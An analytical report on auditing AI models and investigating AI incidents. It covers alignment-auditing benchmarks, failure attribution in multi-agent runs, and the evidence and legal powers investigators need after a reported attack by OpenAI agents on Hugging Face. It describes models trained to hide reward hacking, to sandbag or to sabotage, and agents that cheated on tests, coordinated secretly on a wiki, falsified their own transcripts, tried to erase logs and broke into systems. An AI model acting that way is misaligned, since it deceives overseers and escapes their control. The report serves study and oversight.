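In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, a form of reward hacking, and to conceal this from anyone who asked. Four teams of people then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which it could restart as often as it liked. A single agent solved it 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early idea, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were crucial to the agents' success, and outsiders usually have neither.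 These rates may overstate the agents' ability, since Anthropic also used this game while developing them.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some models flatter every user, for example, and some invent citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other.

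The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right. This standard is generous, since few readers would be satisfied with an incident report that named ten possible causes.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Found the planted behaviour |
|---|---|
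| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion | about 35% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Edits to the model's activations meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Raw text completion means letting the model continue text outside the usual chat format, where it may reveal things it learned to hide in conversation. In the second and third rows, the agent has the same access to the model, but the results differ by 23 percentage points. One reason is that agents never used the plain version of the tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The honesty edits did harm because they often made models report faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

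How the fault was trained into the model affected the agent's success about as much as the choice of tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned the fault from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% of the time on models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which group it resembles, and so can't tell which success rate to expect.

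Auditors who can only talk to a model also seem to depend on how much it reveals. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for planted biases in medical models and found racial bias most easily, then gender, then age. Its success without access to the models' internals was strongly correlated (0.79) with how often each model openly used the bias in its written reasoning.

### Telling faulty models from sound ones

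Every model in AuditBench has a planted fault, so the benchmark's scores don't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a sound model. Two smaller exercises do test this.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game that AISI ran with partners. Sandbagging means that a model performs below its real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and gave some of the five harmless oddities such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. It caught only one and wrongly accused all three sound models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it found the second sandbagger, but it classified only two of the five models correctly. It would have got the same score by calling every model a sandbagger, and one more right by calling them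 all sound.

The auditor did far better in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work and mixed them with two sound ones. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours and about 2,100 test conversations from an automated auditor. He classified all five models correctly, which coin-flipping would achieve about 3% of the time. The automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but the evidence was lost when it averaged and summarised thousands of them.

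The main difference between the exercises is probably concealment. Nobody had trained Anthropic's sabotaging models to hide, and some wrote openly about sabotage, whereas the team preparing the AISI models was trying to fool the auditors. The ten models in the exercises together are far too few to give an error rate for either situation.

### The right agent and the right step

The other group of tests uses tasks that several AI agents worked on in turns and failed. The investigator, nearly always software, has to name the agent responsible and the step where it went wrong. Agent accuracy is the share of failures in which the investigator names the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it names the exact step.

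In an invented example, a planner, a searcher and a checker have to report how many people visited various museums in 2024, but they fail four times.

| Failed run | True cause | Named cause | Right agent? | Right step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searcher, step 3 | Searcher, step 6 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Planner, step 1 | Planner, step 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Searcher, step 2 | Searcher, step 5 | Yes | No |
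| 4 | Checker, step 8 | Searcher, step 4 | No | No |

Agent accuracy is 3 out of 4, or 75%, and step accuracy is 1 out of 4, or 25%. Blaming the searcher every time would give an agent accuracy of 50% without any investigation. Engineers also need the right step to know what to repair. Suppose that in run 1 the searcher opened the 2023 report at step 3 and copied the number from it at step 6. Engineers who believed the diagnosis would examine how the searcher copies numbers, which worked correctly, instead of why it opened that report.

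Who&When, the 2025 benchmark that started this line of work, contains 184 failed runs. Software assembled the team of agents for 126 of them, and people designed the team for the other 58 runs, which tend to be longer. Experts labelled one agent and one step in each run as the cause of the failure. In the first results, the named step matched the experts' label in 25.5% of the runs with software-assembled teams and 8.8% of the runs with human-designed teams.

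Later methods do better. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *RAFFLES*, have one model propose a fault while others check both the proposal and the reasons for it, and repeat this until the answer improves. *FALAT* (2026) searches for the fault by following how steps depend on each other. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, don't ask a model for its opinion at all. They run the transcript through a small open model and score each step by how unusual the resulting activations look. The trouble is that the consequences of a mistake often look stranger than the mistake itself, so they pass some of the suspicion back:

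new score of step *i* = *S*ᵢ + *γB*ᵢ

Here *S*ᵢ is the step's own score, *B*ᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how much each one draws on step *i*, and *γ* is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose a wrong click scores 3 and the failed retry that follows it, which ends the run, scores 5. Judged by these scores alone, the retry looks like the cause. With *γ* = 1, the click's score rises to 3 + 5 = 8, while the retry's stays at 5 because no steps follow it.

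| Step accuracy on Who&When | Teams assembled by software | Teams designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| First results, 2025 | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | over 50% | over 20% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues | 47.6% | 34.5% |

The order of the last three rows is uncertain because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested on only half of the runs. This leaves 29 runs in the second set, so a single run changes a score by more than three percentage points. The gap between agent and step accuracy is clear, however. *FALAT* names the right agent in 73.0% of the runs in the second set, but the right step in only 29.1%.

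A method's step accuracy means little without the score of a simple rule on the same data, and some of the scores are less impressive by that comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared methods with rules that ignore the content of a run. On the second set of Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the first results. In some of the paper's own tests with customer-service agents, the same rule was right 67% to 96% of the time, and no other method tested there beat it. On other data, several published systems clearly beat these rules, one by a factor of about three.

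### What missing evidence costs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, come closest to measuring how much harder it is to find the cause of a failure without good records. They collected 220 failed runs with complete records, had experts label the causes, and then varied how much of each record they gave an AI investigator.

| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
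|---|---|---|
| Full record, and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the task or system | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs to each step | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Limiting the record to the agents' outputs reduces the number of correctly identified steps by about 30 across the 220 failures, a drop of more than two-fifths. Outputs show what each agent wrote but not what it had just read, so an investigator can't tell whether an agent received faulty data or misused good data. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, which records only outputs, impossible to diagnose reliably.

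Being able to rerun the system added only three points, which is surprising given how much resampling revealed about Mythos 5. But the investigator used reruns only to check what it already suspected from the record, and mostly replayed single steps.

The evidence on access to a model's internals is mixed. In AuditBench, tools that read or alter activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models that had learned from conversations, the tools made almost no difference when the training against confession was weaker, and lowered the average by more than three points when it was stronger. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's 2025 finding that interpretability was a key to winning. But the agents in AuditBench couldn't search the training data, and a small model may be bad at using noisy readings. The best tools in AuditBench needed no access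 to activations, though some required control over the model's exact input text, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

A model's internal activations may be more useful for detecting whether a run failed than for finding the cause. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activations were from those in successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, this measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time. A similar measure based on the text did so 55% of the time, and a language model judging the transcript did so 43% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The agents often ended failed tasks as politely as successful ones. However, the text measure reached about 80% when a different model played the customer.

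### When the answer key is wrong

These scores assume that the experts' labels are correct. For its benchmark, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts separately mark every step they considered a cause of failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert blamed, all three blamed 16.2%, two blamed 27.8%, and only one blamed 56.1%.

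These figures allow a rough estimate of how a human expert would score. For every 100 blamed steps, the experts made about 160 marks (3 × 16.2 + 2 × 27.8 + 56.1). If one expert blames a step, the chance that a second expert also blames it is

(3 × 16.2 + 27.8) ÷ 160 ≈ 48%

So if one good human investigator were marked against another, they would appear to be wrong about half the time. The comparison with Who&When isn't exact, because these experts could blame as many steps as they liked and may have agreed more about the main cause. But it suggests that software with a step accuracy of 48% may not be as far behind people as it seems.

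The experts may also mean different things by "cause". In Who&When, the decisive step is the one that introduced the error. Chen and colleagues choose the point where failure became inevitable. If the checker in run 1 had the job of catching outdated figures, the cause would be the searcher under Who&When's definition and the checker under Chen and colleagues' definition. Both answers are reasonable, but each would count as wrong on the other benchmark.

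Naagarajan and Streif found that a failure sometimes has no decisive step, meaning an action after which the task could no longer succeed. They replayed 596 failures and found such a step in only 66 (11.1%). In the rest, the agent mostly gave up, and by convention the label went to the point where it did so. On one set of runs, one model's answers matched these labels 41% of the time. They matched 85% of the time after the researchers told the model about the convention, so most of its apparent mistakes came from a difference in definitions.

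In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made language models look worse at diagnosis than they are. They score a model by how closely its ranking of suspect steps matches the experts' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. This supports their conclusion for short runs, but the score on long runs still leaves plenty of room for ordinary error.

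When researchers plant a fault in a run, they don't have to argue about where the failure began, but the fault is invented. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting a mistake. *AgenTracer* uses a similar method to make training data for a small model, which beat much larger general models on Who&When by up to 18 percentage points.

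### From tests to real incidents

None of these studies measures how well investigators distinguish a wrong objective from faulty data or a false report, which is usually the first choice they face in an incident. In the auditing games, researchers plant unwanted behaviour, which is a kind of misspecification, and the auditor knows they have probably done so. In the failed-task benchmarks, the task is to find the step responsible in a run that everyone agrees failed. A direct test would mix cases of all three causes, include some cases with two, and measure how often investigators sorted them correctly. The invented sepsis tool, which involved all three, would be a hard case.

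Real failures often have several causes. TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, has an average of four labelled errors per run, and 81% of the runs have more than one. Investigators may also be looking for a fault that isn't there, and then false alarms matter more than any success rate. When Naagarajan and Streif's detector is set to flag 10% of successful runs, about 25% of its alarms would be correct if 5% of all runs failed, and only 6% if 1% failed.

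Planted faults may make the tests too easy or too hard. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training can leave unusually clear traces inside a model, which would make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that emerged gradually. Taylor and colleagues suspect that models deliberately built to fool auditors may be harder to catch than models that went wrong by accident. Most of the investigating software ran on models from 2025, so current models would probably score higher. The differences between conditions, such as the drop in score when the inputs are unavailable, are likely to hold for longer than the scores.

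These benchmarks are imperfect, but they usually still expose methods that do badly. Without AuditBench, an auditor might reasonably have expected the honesty edits to help. Chen and colleagues found that one common method, which repeatedly halves the record to find the fault, named the right step only 13% of the time, even with full records. If a method struggles to find one mistake that certainly exists, it is unlikely to work when there may be three or none.

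But a low score can also mean that a tool is better suited to a different kind of fault. The agent in AuditBench did slightly worse with Petri's summaries than with chat alone, yet Bowman identified all three saboteurs from conversations produced by Anthropic's internal version of Petri. Petri's standard scenarios mostly give a model the chance to commit serious sabotage, which probably explains why they worked better on saboteurs than on models that flatter people or invent citations.

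## What access and records would make attributions more reliable?

Investigators would gain most from a record of everything the system received at each step, a working copy of the exact model, and a legal right to use both. The benchmark tests by Chen, Wang and colleagues showed how much harder it is to diagnose a failure from outputs alone. At present, the company under investigation usually decides what outsiders can access beyond those outputs.

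### METR's proposal

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR proposed a standard for outside investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead this work or at least review it thoroughly. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR also suggests narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts.

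METR's main questions and the access it asks for correspond roughly to the rival explanations like this:

| Question | Access needed | What the answer helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do, and did it deceive anyone? | Complete transcripts, interviews with staff | Misreporting |
| Under what conditions did it happen, and how did the agent's reasoning change? | Transcripts, or the environment it worked in | Wrong instructions or bad inputs |
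| Does it happen again in similar situations? | The ability to run every model involved | Whether correcting the inputs stops it |
| Did training reinforce the behaviour? | Automated searches of the training data | Misspecification, or faulty training examples |
| Does it disappear without part of the training data? | Retraining | The same, by experiment |

Other questions on METR's list concern danger more than cause. For example, whether the agent would have done something worse matters to a regulator, but knowing this doesn't help an investigator tell a wrong objective from bad data. METR also asks whether the developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes, which few incident reports test. METR designed the list for agents that misbehave, so someone investigating the hypothetical sepsis tool would have to add a question about the laboratory feed.

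### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The day after METR published its proposal, OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to METR's own and covered the models, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, whether they hid anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and OpenAI's safeguards, inquiry and planned fixes.

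That list favoured one kind of cause, because the investigators could collect evidence that impossible tasks had pushed the agents to cheat but couldn't look for evidence that training had taught them to. OpenAI did examine the training, and published evidence that the training had rewarded cheating. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. But Wijk and colleagues had no remit to check OpenAI's claims.

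Whether the behaviour is part of a wider pattern also bears on its cause, because faults in ExploitGym can't fully explain behaviour that agents also showed elsewhere. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May, two months before the attack. Less than two weeks after the investigators published, Reuters reported another case. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's agents had spent about two months using a largely dormant wiki to share ways of cheating on tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after the Reuters story.

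Critics objected to the limits on time as well. OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. It first invited the investigators for two days on site, and two further visits brought the total to six. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, objected to the choice of subject, saying in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was.

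Wijk and colleagues stand by their answers to the seven questions. They say that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also list questions they could not settle because of the limits. One researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests, but they could not follow this up. They also cannot rule out that agents rewrote their own logs after 13 July.

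The time available affected what the team found. Ajeya Cotra told The New York Times, as cited by The Indian Express, that the team did not learn how the agents had organised themselves until its last day. The team would have missed this under the original two-day plan.

OpenAI says that the collaboration sets an important precedent and that it will use what it learned to support future investigations better. The investigators also praise OpenAI's openness, but they admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, made much the same criticism, telling Nolan that METR has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because its access depends entirely on the company.

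A fair criticism of OpenAI's record-keeping is that the agents' records were stored where a reset could erase them. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, and they attribute the gap partly to resets of the isolated computers the agents worked on. Some agents tried to trigger such resets on purpose. Given these resets, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, goes too far in asking why OpenAI did not preserve about 10% of the agents' logs.

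### What air accident investigators have

The system Wildeford has in mind depends on legal powers as much as on technology. Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want Congress to create a federal body for AI incidents modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the NTSB can subpoena evidence, talk to employees and hire outside experts, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Manufacturers normally take part because they know the aircraft best, but the board decides what to examine.

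Airliners also carry recorders built to survive a crash. Morales, in *Investigators recover black boxes from UPS plane crash*, says they can withstand 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds and 1,100 degrees Celsius for half an hour. AI logs need protection from the agents they record. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their own transcripts, and METR's *Updates* page summarises an October post arguing that companies should therefore protect logging and monitoring tools as critical security infrastructure. That month, a METR employee and a Redwood employee also reported finding several new vulnerabilities during three weeks of attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

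The law separates finding the cause of an air accident from assigning blame. International rules make preventing accidents the sole objective of an investigation, and American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. Ars Technica's *US scrambles to stop Internet users re-creating dead pilots’ voices* (2026) notes that the board still usually releases its factual reports and evidence, though federal law forbids it to release cockpit audio.

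The duty to preserve evidence and the power to demand it would both be easy to apply to AI, but they would have to be introduced together. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model behind the Hugging Face attack. If the encrypted copy still exists, OpenAI has preserved the evidence, but nobody has been able to examine it.

Deciding when to investigate is harder. People notice when an airliner crashes, but an agent can break out of a company's test environment without anyone outside the company finding out. METR's survey of four developers, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Arnold and Llerena would open investigations only after clear triggers, which works only if companies are required to report those triggers.

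There is also far more material to review. If each of the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts were five million tokens long, or nearly four million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to finish them. An AI safety board would therefore have to use AI models in its analysis, preferably ones that had no part in the incident.

### The law in December 2026

The EU has the strongest rules for preserving evidence, but most of them don't apply yet. Its AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category that includes many medical tools, to log events automatically. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months and the system's technical documentation for ten years. The documentation must state what the developers designed the system to optimise. Under that rule, investigators of the sepsis tool could have looked up its objective instead of reconstructing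 it. After a serious incident, the developer must tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The EU has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The EU AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply. Their developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to Nolan, they have 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. They must also document the incident and possible remedies, but the Act doesn't specify which transcripts or model versions to keep, so the duty is mainly to report. These reports may not become public either. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki,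 but would not say when.

No US federal law requires companies to disclose such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US wouldn't cover the attacks by OpenAI's agents. California's 2025 law, for example, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Some kinds of deception qualify, but a loss of control does so only if it causes death or injury. The report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Reports under either law disclose that an incident happened but don't preserve the evidence of its cause.

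Members of Congress have mostly relied on letters. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI why it had given investigators data from only a limited period, and cited the case as a reason to pass a bill requiring independent audits. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained that OpenAI had failed to release the logs he had asked for. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sent 16 questions ahead of a planned subcommittee investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A committee can subpoena a company's logs, but the company may already have deleted them.

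AI companies have offered voluntary access in the meantime. In October, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that leaders of the major developers had signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent outside auditors. Anthropic also plans to have "embedded evaluators" with access similar to an employee's. They could see how a model is trained before anything goes wrong, which no visiting investigator can do. But Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first evaluator, pays it directly, and already runs a joint business group with it.

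Britain has only a proposal. In November 2026, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that it would seek an international agreement on human oversight of AI, independent checks and incident disclosure. Disclosure alone would help investigators no more than the American state laws do.

### Privacy, secrets, cost and lawyers

Conversations with a chat assistant can contain medical details, confessions and other people's secrets, so keeping them longer carries a risk. Aviation handles a similar problem by recording the cockpit and restricting who may listen. That protection recently failed after the NTSB published spectrograms (charts of sound) from a fatal cargo plane crash. In Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), a man with no background in audio describes using AI tools to reconstruct the pilots' voices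 from them in about ten minutes. The NTSB temporarily took its entire public collection of evidence offline. Investigators of AI failures who publish processed versions of private logs should expect people to try to reconstruct the originals.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, says makers of aircraft and nuclear systems care about their intellectual property too and still give investigators access. The Hugging Face case partly supports her point. OpenAI let the investigators read unredacted transcripts but allowed only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the published report, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators didn't think this weakened their conclusions. The arrangement would be more convincing if someone other than OpenAI decided what to redact.

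Storage is probably the weakest objection, at least for serious incidents. At five million tokens each and about four bytes per token, the 1,300 transcripts would take up roughly 26 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Analysing them used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Keeping every user's conversations would cost far more, but an investigator doesn't need them all. A company could keep ordinary logs briefly and preserve the relevant ones, along with the model, as soon as somebody reports harm.

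The legal risk is harder to remove. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to write down as little as possible, and Cruise left the most damaging fact out of its written reports. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the German wiki, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. American aviation law keeps investigators' conclusions out of court, and a similar rule for AI would make candour less risky. The protection shouldn't extend to the underlying data, because the people injured in the Tesla crash in Florida needed the car's recording to make their case.

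### Insurers as investigators

Insurers could require better evidence without a new law. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Insurers would approve technical specialists in advance so that a company could call one in immediately, and industry bodies would write standard templates for the reports. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to pool incident data in a database and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents.

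A company that wants its insurer to pay a claim has a strong incentive to keep its logs, and report templates would make cases easier to compare. But insurers see only failures that lead to claims, and a hidden bias like the health-cost algorithm's might never lead to one. The reports would also be of little use to outsiders unless insurers shared them.

Insurers also have a financial interest in which cause is found. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies should for now exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Under such a policy, an insurer would pay if a hospital's own data feed caused the harm but not if the supplier's model did. The specialist who writes the forensic report should therefore not depend on the insurer for future work.
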